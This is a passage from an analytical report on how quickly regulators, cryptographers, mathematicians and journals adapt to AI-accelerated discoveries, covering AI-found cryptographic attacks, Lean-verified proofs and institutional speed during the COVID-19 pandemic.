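The trial tested a product from 2021, and manufacturers had released newer versions by the time the full results appeared. A hospital therefore has to decide whether the old evidence applies to the new version. The FDA's change plans are meant to address this problem, but they can only cover changes that someone foresaw.

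Drugs that AI helped to design face the same kind of wait. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the target and the molecule for rentosertib, a treatment for a disease that scars the lungs. In a phase 2 trial of 71 patients, published in June 2025, those on the highest dose gained about 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost about 20. The company says it took about 18 months to go from a target to a molecule ready for safety tests, much less than usual. But if phase 3 and review take the average times in the table, they will not finish until 2030.

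Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, was further along. In December 2025 Takeda announced that the drug had met its main goals in two phase 3 trials. Its designers relied heavily on simulations of how molecules bind and used machine learning as one tool among several, so people disagree about whether to call it AI-designed. At the end of 2025 no regulator had approved a drug that was clearly AI-designed. Amodei expects AI to produce drugs so effective that they pass trials quickly. A large effect does take fewer patients to detect, but side effects that develop slowly would still take just as long to appear.

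### How cryptographers chose new standards

Testing cryptography doesn't require following patients, so its institutions should find it easier to keep up. Most secure communication depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in any reasonable time. A large enough quantum computer, a machine that calculates with the quantum states of particles, could solve the problems now in use. Nobody has built one that large, but an adversary can record encrypted messages today and read them once it has one.

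The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) therefore asked cryptographers for replacements in 2016. It assessed 82 proposals from 25 countries, published drafts in 2023 and finished the first three standards on August 13, 2024, according to NIST (2024). The two main standards, ML-KEM for exchanging secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, depend on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The third, a backup for signatures, uses different mathematics in case the lattice problems prove easier than they look.

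Researchers spent most of the eight years trying to break the proposed systems. Nobody knows how to prove that these systems are secure, so cryptographers come to trust a design after many capable people have tried for a long time to break it and failed. AI changes how much evidence of security a year of failed attempts provides.

One example is HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme. After 18 months of evaluation, NIST advanced it and eight other candidates for a further set of standards to a third round (NIST, *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*). On July 28, 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* announced an attack that "significantly weakens" HAWK. An AI model had found and verified the attack in about 60 hours, according to The Hacker News (2026). The attack cut the estimated work of recovering a secret key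 for the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Attacking the larger versions remained impractical.

HAWK's designers withdrew it about 17 hours after the announcement. The company newsletter qtonicquantum points out that they had known of the attack since June, so they had weeks to check the mathematics. Withdrawal was also easy because HAWK was still a candidate that nobody relied on, and its designers could make the decision themselves. Removing a scheme from a billion devices takes much longer.

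### Two weeks to judge an attack

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a quantum attack on the type of lattice problem behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, along with results that strengthened the case for some other lattice systems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, appeared the same day. Several members had received the results on November 16, so the assessment took two weeks, which is still very fast for a set of new mathematical papers.

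The panel concluded that the attack "falls far short" of breaking the standards. Its importance is theoretical, because the computation it needs would grow much more slowly than anyone had expected if designers made each component of these systems bigger. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep their components at a fixed size and add more of them to increase security, and the attack works poorly against that design. Even against the smallest versions, it would need far more than 2^1000 operations on a quantum computer, which is much more work than the older attacks need, and those are also impractical.

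The panel expected others to improve the attack soon, and it used AI models itself to optimise the method and estimate the resources required. It advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the old systems with far fewer resources. It also urged NIST to standardise more systems with different designs, even if they are somewhat less efficient. On December 3, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

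| Task | Time |
|---|---|
| Panel assesses the new attack | 2 weeks |
| NIST responds after publication | 3 days |
| NIST evaluates one round of signature candidates | 18 months |
| NIST chooses the first three standards | 8 years |
| US agencies move their most sensitive systems | Over 7 years from the standards, if they meet the deadlines |
| Past standards reach full use | 10 to 20 years |

The panel was fast in large part because it only had to decide whether one attack threatened two known systems, which it could do with a calculation. Choosing a standard takes longer because it means judging attacks that nobody has found yet. AI could shorten that too, if a month of intensive machine attempts can replace years of human ones. But cryptographers would need to know which attacks failed and how much effort went into them, and they can't learn this if companies publish only their successes.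 The panel therefore asked AI companies to report what they attempted, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each.

A second set of discoveries has been harder for outsiders to judge. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. They had reported the details to the US government and consulted it on what to publish. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses don't affect NIST's new standards. Keeping the details private gives defenders time, but it prevents the open assessment that the lattice results received.

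### Replacing what people already use

A new cryptography standard protects people only after they install products that use it. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024) explains why this has historically taken 10 to 20 years. Standards groups first revise the rules computers use to communicate. Programmers update the software that many applications share, manufacturers redesign security chips to handle larger keys, and the organisations that issue digital certificates change their systems. Many applications can switch only after this work is done, and customers then have to buy and install the new versions. Much of the work has to happen in order, so one late supplier can delay everyone who depends on it.

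The government can move a deadline much faster than it can upgrade its systems. In 2022 it set a target of 2035 for federal agencies (The Hacker News, 2026). On June 22, 2026, the White House's executive order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) brought much of that work forward. Agencies must protect key exchange in their most important systems by the end of 2030, and digital signatures by the end of 2031. If they meet these deadlines, they will finish more than seven years after NIST completed the standards and 15 years after it called for proposals.

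Limited testing capacity could still delay them. NIST also runs a programme that tests security products, and agencies can't install a product until it has been tested, whatever the deadline. The order required NIST to speed up those tests by mid-December 2026. A NIST official told CyberScoop that the agency had made progress "in spite of" losing staff, and that it would be much further ahead with its queue if it hadn't lost them.

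Moving to quantum-resistant encryption is easier for new equipment than for old. From January 1, 2027, new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). Some older equipment can't be updated, so its owners have to isolate or replace it. The review panel wants designers to build systems in which one encryption method can be swapped for another without rebuilding the rest. This is Collingridge's advice to prefer technologies whose mistakes people can correct. If designers had followed it 20 years ago, the present move would be much quicker.

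Organisations that control their own systems can go faster. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish their moves several years from now but have brought that date forward to the first half of 2027. Chris Hickman, of the security company Keyfactor, told Otto that the work will be hardest for operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water, that lack the money or staff to move as quickly.

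## How quickly do scientists change what they accept as proof and good practice?

The standard of proof in mathematics and good practice in biology are habits shared by the people who review papers, train students and hire colleagues. They change only when enough of those people start to behave differently. Nobody can introduce new ones on a single day, as NIST did when it published its first three quantum-resistant cryptography standards, although replacing the old systems will take years.

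Max Planck, one of the founders of quantum physics, wrote that a new scientific truth gains acceptance because "its opponents eventually die" and a new generation grows up familiar with it.

### After a leading scientist dies

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested a version of Planck's claim on biomedical research. Among 12,935 eminent life scientists, they identified 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61. They used software that groups papers by subject to find the small fields where each had been publishing, then compared those fields with similar ones whose leading scientist had lived.

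After a death, papers by the scientist's former co-authors fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison fields, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Co-authors had written only about one paper in nine, so the field's total output rose by about 5%, though this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. The extra papers were unusually good, at least by citations. Among authors who had never worked with the dead scientist, the number of papers in the most-cited 1% rose by about 38%, while the number in the least-cited quarter did not rise.

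Most of the scientists behind this growth were new to the field. They worked on its usual questions but brought more recent ideas from elsewhere. The scientists who died had rarely been in a position to shut newcomers out. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that judge NIH grants, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a famous name. The growth was larger after the deaths of the most eminent scientists. It seems to have been smaller where surviving co-authors sat on grant panels or held much of the field's funding, though that evidence is weaker.

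So a dominant scientist can hold back a field, as Planck's remark suggests. But Azoulay and colleagues counted papers, which doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind. The newcomers were mostly experienced scientists rather than a new generation, and their work did not generally overturn what the field believed. The newcomers also published no more in total than before, so other fields lost the papers that these fields gained. Earlier studies directly examined whether older scientists are slower to accept revolutionary ideas and found little evidence that they are.

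### Seventeen years from research to practice

People in medical research often say that a finding takes an average of 17 years to reach patients. The figure usually comes from a 2000 paper by Andrew Balas and Suzanne Boren, but two other groups reached the same number by measuring something else. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011) tracked down all three estimates in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*.

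| Source of the figure | What it measured |
|---|---|
| Balas and Boren, 2000 | Original research to use in practice, adding up separate studies of separate steps |
| Grant and colleagues, 2003 | Four generations of papers, each citing the one before, behind advances in the care of newborns (13 to 21 years) |
| Wratschko, 2009 | Discovery of a drug to its sale (10 to 17 years, so 17 is the maximum) |

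Balas and Boren's sum is uncertain even if their sources are accepted. The original study for one of the steps gave a range of 6 to 13 years, and Morris and colleagues calculate that including this range makes the total 17 to 23 years. They suggest that the three figures may agree because citation records and people's memories go back only so far, which limits how long a delay anyone can measure. *How long does biomedical research take?* also warns that the agreement hides differences that matter for policy. Even so, the 17-year figure has gained ground since Morris and colleagues questioned it, according to *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application*.

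An average delay between research and practice would be of limited use even if someone had measured it well, because delays vary widely and a shorter one isn't always better. Research cited in one set of British clinical guidelines ranged from brand new to 49 years old, with a median age of eight years. Clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks became a standard recommendation six years after a review of the evidence, and a shorter delay would have helped. But another heart attack drug, lidocaine, reached patients too soon, and doctors widely used it as a preventive for 25 years with no evidence that it worked.

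Research is worth less the longer it takes to improve health. Morris and colleagues cite an estimate that British research on heart disease earned a return of 9% a year in better health, assuming a 17-year lag. The return would be 13% with a ten-year lag and 6% with a 25-year lag.

One of the studies reviewed suggests that publishing articles that explain statistical methods could be an inexpensive way to speed up their adoption in medicine. A paper introducing a new method to the field took four to six years to collect 25 citations, while an article explaining a method could collect 500 in the same time.

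### Proofs too long for people to check

Azoulay and colleagues expected less resistance to newcomers in fields where people work alone or in small groups, and pure mathematics is one of them. A theorem needs no trials or regulatory approval, so any delay in accepting it comes almost entirely from mathematicians themselves.

For most of the history of mathematics, a proof was an argument that another mathematician could read and check. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 cases, which the computer checked. Many mathematicians were uneasy about accepting a proof that nobody could check by hand.

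Thomas Hales had the same problem with the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal-sized balls is denser than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges. His 1998 proof combined a long text with large computer calculations. A team of referees worked on it for years and reported that they were 99% certain it was right but could not check all the calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* published it in 2005 anyway. Hales then led a project to remove the remaining doubt, and the project finished in 2014.

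His project produced a formal proof. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the basic rules of logic. Mathematicians write the theorem and every step of the argument in a language like Lean, and a small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from what came before. Until recently, people had to do most of that writing, and a line that any expert would accept at a glance could take hours to spell out.

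| Result | Proof | Machine-checked proof | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-colour theorem | 1976 | 2005 | 29 years |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 1995 | 2026 | 31 years |
| Kepler conjecture | 1998 | 2014 | 16 years |
| Navier–Stokes problem | September 2026 | September 2026 | 17 hours |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis refuted | October 2026 | October 2026 | None, released together |
| Riemann hypothesis | November 2026 | November 2026 | None, released as Lean code |

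The longest gaps overstate how slow the work was, since for much of that time nobody was trying. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, was still formalising a modern proof of Fermat's Last Theorem when an Anthropic model finished formalising an older one. In *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, he congratulated the company on completing a 20-year-old list of 100 formalisation challenges.

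Ordinary mathematicians can now verify their own papers too. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that anyone with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow. Buzzard, introducing the post, doubted that he would have believed it in 2024. Verification went from needing a specialist to being available to the whole profession in about two years, although most mathematicians don't yet do it routinely.

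### One day to certify a famous proof

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns a function that encodes the prime numbers. The hypothesis is that all the interesting points where the function equals zero lie on one line. If it holds, the primes are spread out about as evenly as they could be. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that people announce proofs every year and almost all are wrong. Normally, experts would look for the mistake and, if they found none, spend months or years deciding whether to believe the proof.

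On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean code, with no paper. The maintainers of Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. Their report, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), explains the four things they checked.

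They first checked the statement, because even a flawless proof would not establish the result if it proved the wrong statement. Mathlib already contained a version of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had examined. Dozens of people then ran the code and confirmed that it worked. Two separate programs compared the proved theorem with Mathlib's version and found that the two were identical. Finally, several independent checkers examined the logic, in case Lean's own kernel had a flaw. Two of those checkers have been mathematically proved never to accept a false argument. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran his own tests on all 175,187 files and found no errors.

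Nobody needed to follow the argument to do any of this. People had to read a short statement carefully, and computers did the rest.

Such care is necessary because "checked in Lean" can mean much less. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, fewer than half of them with Lean code. Three of the papers without code have since been retracted because of a sign error, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes, Buzzard says that for about 38 of 290 results the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper settles Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a lesser result from the same paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who assumed the code proved each paper's main theorem would be wrong about 13% of the time.

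### The end of a 27-year-old assumption

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis shows how fast a whole field can drop an assumption. The hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, which has n switches, each on or off, and a list of conditions. Each condition names three switches and a position for each, and it is satisfied if at least one of the three is in its named position. The task is to find out whether any setting of the switches satisfies every condition.

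Trying every setting takes 2^n attempts. Faster methods exist, but in 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the hypothesis that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps, where c is some fixed number above zero. Computer scientists could not prove this hypothesis, but they used it to prove many results of the form "if the hypothesis is true, then this other problem can't be solved quickly either".

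In late October 2026 an OpenAI model found a method for which the exponent, leaving out constants and smaller terms, is

n × log log n ÷ √(log n)

As n grows, this becomes an ever smaller fraction of n. No fixed c can stay below that fraction, so the hypothesis is false. On October 28, within days of the announcement, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that he had not verified the proof himself but that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was "toast". Before machine checking, few experts would have given up such a central assumption because of a proof they hadn't read.

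Unlike the opponents in Planck's remark, Impagliazzo and Paturi are willing to engage with the proof that refuted their own hypothesis. Fortnow reports that they and a third expert, Ryan Williams, will work with OpenAI to verify and study it. The hypothesis was probably easier to give up because it had always been a conjecture. Results that assumed it have lost their support, but many may still be true, and the new method gives nothing new for well-known problems such as the travelling salesman problem.

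### Understanding comes later

Mathematicians can learn from a machine-checked proof that a theorem is true without learning why. They care about the reason because it helps them prove other theorems.

An explanation of why the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false came quickly. Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each posted a follow-up proof that aimed for simplicity instead of the best possible result, and Fortnow recommends that readers start with O'Donnell's. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported a simpler refutation a month after the first. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a separate refutation, found by one of the company's models. It appeared on a preprint site that labels how well people understand each paper, and its label reads "Human understanding: some parts". Journals have never needed such a label because they could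 assume that at least the author understood the paper.

The Riemann hypothesis will take much longer. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Alpöge released only code because written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. A mathematician who read 20 pages every working day would need about 50 years to finish. Two days after the release, Rubinstein had a 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, up from 164 pages the day before. It reduces the theorem to 13 simpler claims but does not yet prove any of them in full. AI is therefore speeding up explanation as well, but somebody still has to read the explanation and work out how else the ideas can be used.

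Results are also arriving faster than people can absorb them. When the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) heard about the refutation, he was still working through OpenAI's earlier releases, and wrote that "the endless buffet continues". Some enthusiasts want AI to put all of mathematics into Lean as fast as possible. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports the aim but warns that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. Other people will build on the first definitions in the library, and a clumsy definition gets harder to replace as more proofs depend on it.

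### Who gets the credit

Checking the Navier–Stokes proof took less than a day, but mathematicians may argue for years about who deserves credit for it. Live Science reported that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that prompts Buckmaster had typed into its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model.

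A Lean certificate doesn't show where an idea came from. Mathematicians usually settle disputes about that by checking who posted a paper first, which doesn't work when one side's work was unpublished. OpenAI holds the best evidence, which would be records of what the agents read and what the company's staff knew.

The older custom of describing unfinished work to visitors depended on mathematics being slow. Even an unscrupulous visitor would need months to finish the work, and colleagues would notice. One young mathematician surveyed in *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) described a visiting student who heard a laboratory present a problem it was working on and afterwards sent the head of the group a proof that AI had produced. The student had taken only the question, not anybody's method, and mathematicians have no settled rule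 about that. By Bennett Moses's test this is a gap, because it is unclear how the old rule applies. Until mathematicians agree on a rule, some will keep their best questions to themselves.

### What young mathematicians expect

Brandenberger and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) collected 268 responses from graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions between September 17 and October 8, 2026. About 85% of the responses came from graduate students. 69.9% of respondents said they had become less likely over the previous couple of months to stay in academic mathematics.

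If this were a random sample, the true figure would probably be within about six points of that. But Brandenberger and colleagues distributed the survey through colleagues, mailing lists and group chats, and people worried about AI may have been more likely to answer. They acknowledge that this is not rigorous data collection. The question also doesn't show how far anyone's chances had fallen, so a student who went from 90% to 85% counts the same as one who has decided to leave. Almost all the answers came before OpenAI released its hundreds of papers on October 6, so opinion may have changed since.

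In written answers, several respondents said they were less troubled by AI's ability to prove theorems than by not knowing how hiring committees would react to it. One expected committees to demand dozens of papers that their authors barely understood. Another feared a contest between people who could afford the best models and people who couldn't. Of the 181 who said how they paid for an AI subscription, 62% used their own money for at least part of it.

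It is easier for established mathematicians to be cheerful about AI. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, calls AI "a fantastic tool" for him at his stage of career, though he also wants the profession to protect what AI could destroy. Buzzard is extremely excited about the future, but many of his colleagues are upset, according to Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026). In May 2026 Pavel Etingof of MIT wrote a guide for students, *Use of AI in mathematical research*, which urges them to make the most of AI to know more mathematics. The advice is sensible, but students can't tell whether employers will reward them for following it. One respondent complained that individuals kept giving their opinions while nobody spoke officially for departments, journals or funders.

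### Promises that nobody checks

Most sciences have nothing like Lean. A biologist who doubts a colleague's result needs at least the data behind it, and many journals now ask authors to say whether they will share theirs. *Could AI slow science?*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, cites a 2022 study by Gabelica and colleagues of about 1,800 biomedical papers whose authors had said they would share their data. In 93% of cases, they did not.

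Prestigious journals have had trouble as well. When researchers requested the data and code behind 204 papers in *Science*, they got a response for only 44%. Reviewers seldom look at a paper's code before publication, so mistakes can survive for years. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a 2016 finding that one in five genetics papers contained errors caused by spreadsheet software, which had, for example, changed the gene name Septin 2 to the date September 2.

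All those authors had accepted the norm of sharing data, but promising data takes no effort, while preparing a dataset for a stranger takes days and may help a rival. By the time anyone asks for the data, the paper has been published, so the journal can no longer hold it back. Trial registration worked better because editors demanded the registration number before they would consider the paper. They could likewise require authors to deposit their data in a public archive before publication, at least where patients' privacy allows it. Someone would still have to check the files, since authors could deposit useless ones, much as companies left blanks in the trial registry.

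### What changes in days and what takes a career

Scientists can change their minds about a particular result in days if anyone can test it without having to trust the author. This is now true of theorems that come with Lean proofs. Adopting a new tool takes a few years, because people have to learn it and see colleagues benefit. Data sharing will probably spread slowly until journals check for it, no matter how many authors say they support it.

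Rules about credit and hiring are likely to change most slowly, because the people who apply the current rules did well under them and no test shows which rule is right. If mathematicians hold permanent posts for 30 years and retire at an even rate, half of a department will still have been hired under the old criteria 15 years after new ones come in. Professors can vote for new criteria at any age, though, so change doesn't have to wait for retirements, despite Planck's remark. Departments could act together, as the medical journals did in 2005. A department that rewards clear explanations on its own can't do much for its students, because most of them will have to find jobs elsewhere.

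Students can't wait for an agreement either. Someone who began a five-year doctorate in September 2026 will look for a job in 2031, and has to choose a thesis topic long before knowing whether hiring committees will value theorems, explanations or something else.

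## What happened when institutions hurried during the pandemic?

When COVID-19 spread in 2020, journals, funders, ethics boards and regulators all had to hurry at the same time, and each did some of its work several times faster than usual.

| Task | Normal time | Time in the pandemic | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing a vaccine | 10 to 15 years | Under 11 months | Companies overlapped the stages and governments paid in advance |
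| Approving a British drug trial | 30 to 60 days | 6 days or fewer | Officials dealt with it first |
| Deciding on a grant | 200 to 600 days at the NIH | 2 days, later 14, at Fast Grants | A short form and 20 reviewers replaced several committees |
| Publishing a paper at 14 medical journals | 117 days | 60 days | Coronavirus papers went first |

### A vaccine in eleven months

Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on January 11, 2020, and Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, authorised a vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech on December 2. According to GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, developing a vaccine normally takes 10 to 15 years, so this one was developed 11 to 17 times as fast.

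Most vaccine candidates fail, so companies normally finish one stage of testing before paying for the next, and expand production last. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) describes how an American programme changed that order. Companies combined trial stages or ran them side by side, though they still tested each vaccine on a small group of people before starting a large trial. They also began large-scale manufacturing before they knew whether their vaccines worked. The US government took on much of the financial risk and had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020. Britain agreed to buy 40 million doses of the Pfizer vaccine before authorising it, according to BioNTech (2020).

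The MHRA saved time with a rolling review, in which staff assess each batch of data as it arrives instead of waiting for a complete application. The review began in October, according to the agency's *UK medicines regulator gives approval for first UK COVID-19 vaccine*, so it took about two months.

The vaccine trials were quick because the virus was spreading so fast. Pfizer's trial of about 43,000 people had a clear answer in less than four months, once 170 of them had caught COVID-19, 162 on the placebo and eight on the vaccine. With a tenth as many infections, the company might have waited years for the same evidence, however quickly the regulator reviewed it.

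Some of the work that usually takes 10 to 15 years had also been done before the pandemic began. *How COVID-19 has changed medical research funding* (Chinnery, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) points out that the Oxford team behind another vaccine had already tested a similar one against MERS, a related virus. Once regulators had authorised the first vaccines, manufacturing became the bottleneck. By the end of January 2021, companies had released 63.7 million of the 200 million doses they owed the US government by 31 March. GAO reports that one factory waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that used to be ready to ship within a week.

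### A hundred days to a treatment

On Tuesday, March 10, 2020, Peter Horby and Martin Landray of Oxford University wrote the plan for RECOVERY, a trial of treatments for hospital patients. One investigator told The BMJ that they applied for ethics approval that Friday and enrolled the first patient the following Thursday. The trial therefore got approval within six days, a step that normally takes 30 to 60, according to Forge Press' *Godspeed*.

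Doctors in the RECOVERY trial had little extra work to do. A computer assigned each patient at random to usual care or one of four drugs, the consent form was two pages long, and the main outcome was whether the patient died within 28 days. *The RECOVERY trial platform* (Glasziou and Tikkinen, 2021) also credits the research nurses the National Health Service (NHS) already employed, and Britain's chief medical officers, who urged doctors to give unproven treatments only as part of a trial.

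On June 16, Horby and Landray had a result for dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, 98 days after writing the plan. The drug cut deaths by a third among patients on ventilators and by a fifth among others receiving oxygen, according to the University of Oxford's *Low-cost dexamethasone reduces death by up to one third in hospitalised patients* (2020). It didn't help patients who needed neither ventilators nor oxygen. The NHS recommended the drug within four hours, according to Gavi's *The inside story of Recovery*. The full journal article came out eight months later.

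Few other trials did as well. Researchers around the world registered 683 trials in the first 100 days of the pandemic and planned to enrol almost 400,000 people, according to *The worldwide clinical trial research response to the COVID-19 pandemic*. The dexamethasone comparison used 6,425 patients, so 400,000 could have answered about 60 questions equally well. But researchers split them among many small trials. In early randomised trials, the median planned group was 134 patients, according to *Baseline results of a living systematic review for COVID-19 clinical trial registrations*. If a fifth of patients die without treatment, a trial needs 906 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the benefit of a drug that prevents a quarter of those deaths. With 134 in each group, the chance is only about 20%.

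Many trials also duplicated each other. Almost a quarter of the randomised trials registered by June 2020 tested hydroxychloroquine or the related drug chloroquine, according to *Characteristics of the Multiplicity of Randomized Clinical Trials for Coronavirus Disease 2019*. *External control arms* cites a survey of 516 early randomised trials, in which only about 10% had reported results by October 2020 and 30% had never begun recruiting. Ethics boards and regulators judged trials one at a time, and nobody was responsible for checking whether another trial was needed.

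Chinnery and colleagues describe how in Britain, too, small trials competed for a shrinking number of patients after the first wave, sometimes testing similar drugs without knowing about each other. The government then set up a panel to choose which drugs to test. By November 2020, the panel had considered 128.

### Two failures over one drug

On March 28, 2020, the FDA authorised emergency use of hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, for some hospital patients. The law required only a reasonable belief that the drug might work, and the evidence came mainly from laboratory tests and small studies. On June 5, Horby and Landray announced that the drug had not reduced deaths in RECOVERY, a large trial. The FDA withdrew the authorisation ten days later, prompted by those results, according to BioPharma Dive. Doctors had been able to use an ineffective drug under the authorisation for 79 days. Without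 a large trial, they might have kept using it much longer, because dozens of small trials could have produced conflicting results for years.

Journals also handled research on the same drug badly. On May 22 *The Lancet* published an analysis said to be based on the records of 96,000 patients in 671 hospitals. It linked hydroxychloroquine to a higher risk of death, and within three days the World Health Organization had paused its own trial of the drug. The data came from Surgisphere, a small American company. Other scientists soon noticed implausible figures, such as more deaths in Australia than the country had recorded. *The Lancet* retracted the paper on June 4, after the company refused to let independent auditors see the data. The same day, the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted another paper based on Surgisphere's data.

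Hurry was probably only part of the cause. Reviewers seldom see the data behind a paper even in normal times, so a slower review might also have missed the problem. The pandemic did speed up the damage, because doctors and officials acted on the paper at once, but it also sped up the correction. Retractions often take years, and this one took 13 days because hundreds of experts were reading every important paper on the subject. Few papers get that much attention in an ordinary year.

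### Papers that jumped the queue

Horbach (2020) studied 14 medical journals early in the pandemic in *Pandemic Publishing*. The average time from submission to publication for coronavirus papers fell from 117 days to 60, mostly because peer review got faster. *Eurosurveillance* went from 168 days to 10, but *Viruses* stayed at 37 and *Archives of Virology* got slower.

The sample has two flaws that bias the results in opposite directions. It ended in early April 2020, so it could not include papers about the new virus that took longer than three months, which makes journals look faster than they were. But Horbach also included papers on older coronaviruses, which makes journals look slower. At *PLoS ONE* these "pandemic" papers took 209 days on average, so authors must have submitted many of them in 2019, before there was any reason to hurry. A later study, *Publication Patterns' Changes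 due to the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020), reported an average time to acceptance of 19 days for papers on COVID-19 and 91 days for others.

Some journals changed how they reviewed papers. *eLife* asked for fewer extra experiments, and a Royal Society journal recruited 700 reviewers who promised to report within 48 hours. But journals gained speed largely by handling COVID-19 papers first. Horbach found no speed-up for other subjects. *Trade-off between urgency and reduced editorial capacity*, which covers 16 medical and ecology journals, reports that papers overall took longer to publish in 2020. Lockdowns must have caused some of that delay. They also closed laboratories and held up trials of treatments for other diseases, according to *Competing with a pandemic*.

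Giving a few papers priority can make them much faster to process while delaying the rest only slightly. In the simple queue with a 95% load, the average case takes 20 days. If one case in ten goes to the front, those cases take about two days and the others about 22.

medRxiv, a preprint server for medicine, let authors avoid the queue entirely. It had opened only in June 2019. By May 7, 2020, it and bioRxiv together held close to 2,800 papers on COVID-19. The RECOVERY team posted its dexamethasone paper there on June 22, more than three weeks before a journal published a preliminary version.

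### Grants in two days

In April 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen, the technology executive Patrick Collison and the bioengineer Patrick Hsu started Fast Grants, a privately funded scheme for COVID-19 research. They had expected the US government to release emergency money within days, but found leading virologists still waiting for permission to redirect existing grants. The application form took less than half an hour to fill in, and the first winners heard within 48 hours. Later rounds took up to two weeks, according to the founders' article *What we learned doing Fast Grants*, published by a16z.

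The scheme received more than 6,000 applications and made just over 260 grants, so about 4% succeeded. Twenty reviewers, mostly early in their careers, each worked perhaps 20 to 40 hours, which comes to four to eight minutes of reviewing per application. The founders accepted this because they wanted to find promising projects quickly rather than rank every applicant fairly.

In a later survey of recipients, 64% said the work would not have happened without the grant, and another 32% said the grant had sped it up by a few months. Only 81 recipients took part, and gratitude may have influenced their answers. The founders suspect that most recipients would eventually have found money elsewhere, and their best guess is that some important work happened about six months earlier. Asking rejected applicants whether their projects went ahead anyway would have been a better test.

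Other institutions could also delay projects that had been funded quickly. Fast Grants paid for several American drug trials, but few took place, usually because university ethics boards were slow to approve them.

Britain's public funders ran a similar experiment from the end of March to the end of June 2020, aiming to decide on each application within ten days. Chinnery and colleagues, who worked for one of those funders, report that panels funded only about 10% of about 650 applications, although money was not short. The easier form may have encouraged weaker proposals, and some researchers relabelled their existing work as COVID-19 research. Reviewers grew tired, and the schedule put considerable strain on staff. AI is now making applications easier to write in every field, but reviewers no longer have the emergency that led them to work weekends.

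### What lasted

Most of the extra speed in peer review disappeared quickly. *Covid-19 refereeing duration and impact in major medical journals* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2022) found that major medical journals reviewed COVID-19 papers 1.9 to 3.4 times as fast as normal between January and May 2020. Papers submitted that November and December had no such advantage.

The Medical Research Council kept a funding panel that met every six weeks, while its ordinary panels met three times a year. But by 2025–26 UKRI, the council's parent body, typically took about 19 times as long as the emergency target to decide whether to fund researchers' own projects. British trials also slowed down. In 2025 the government said commercial trials took more than 250 days to set up on average, and it aimed to cut this to 150.

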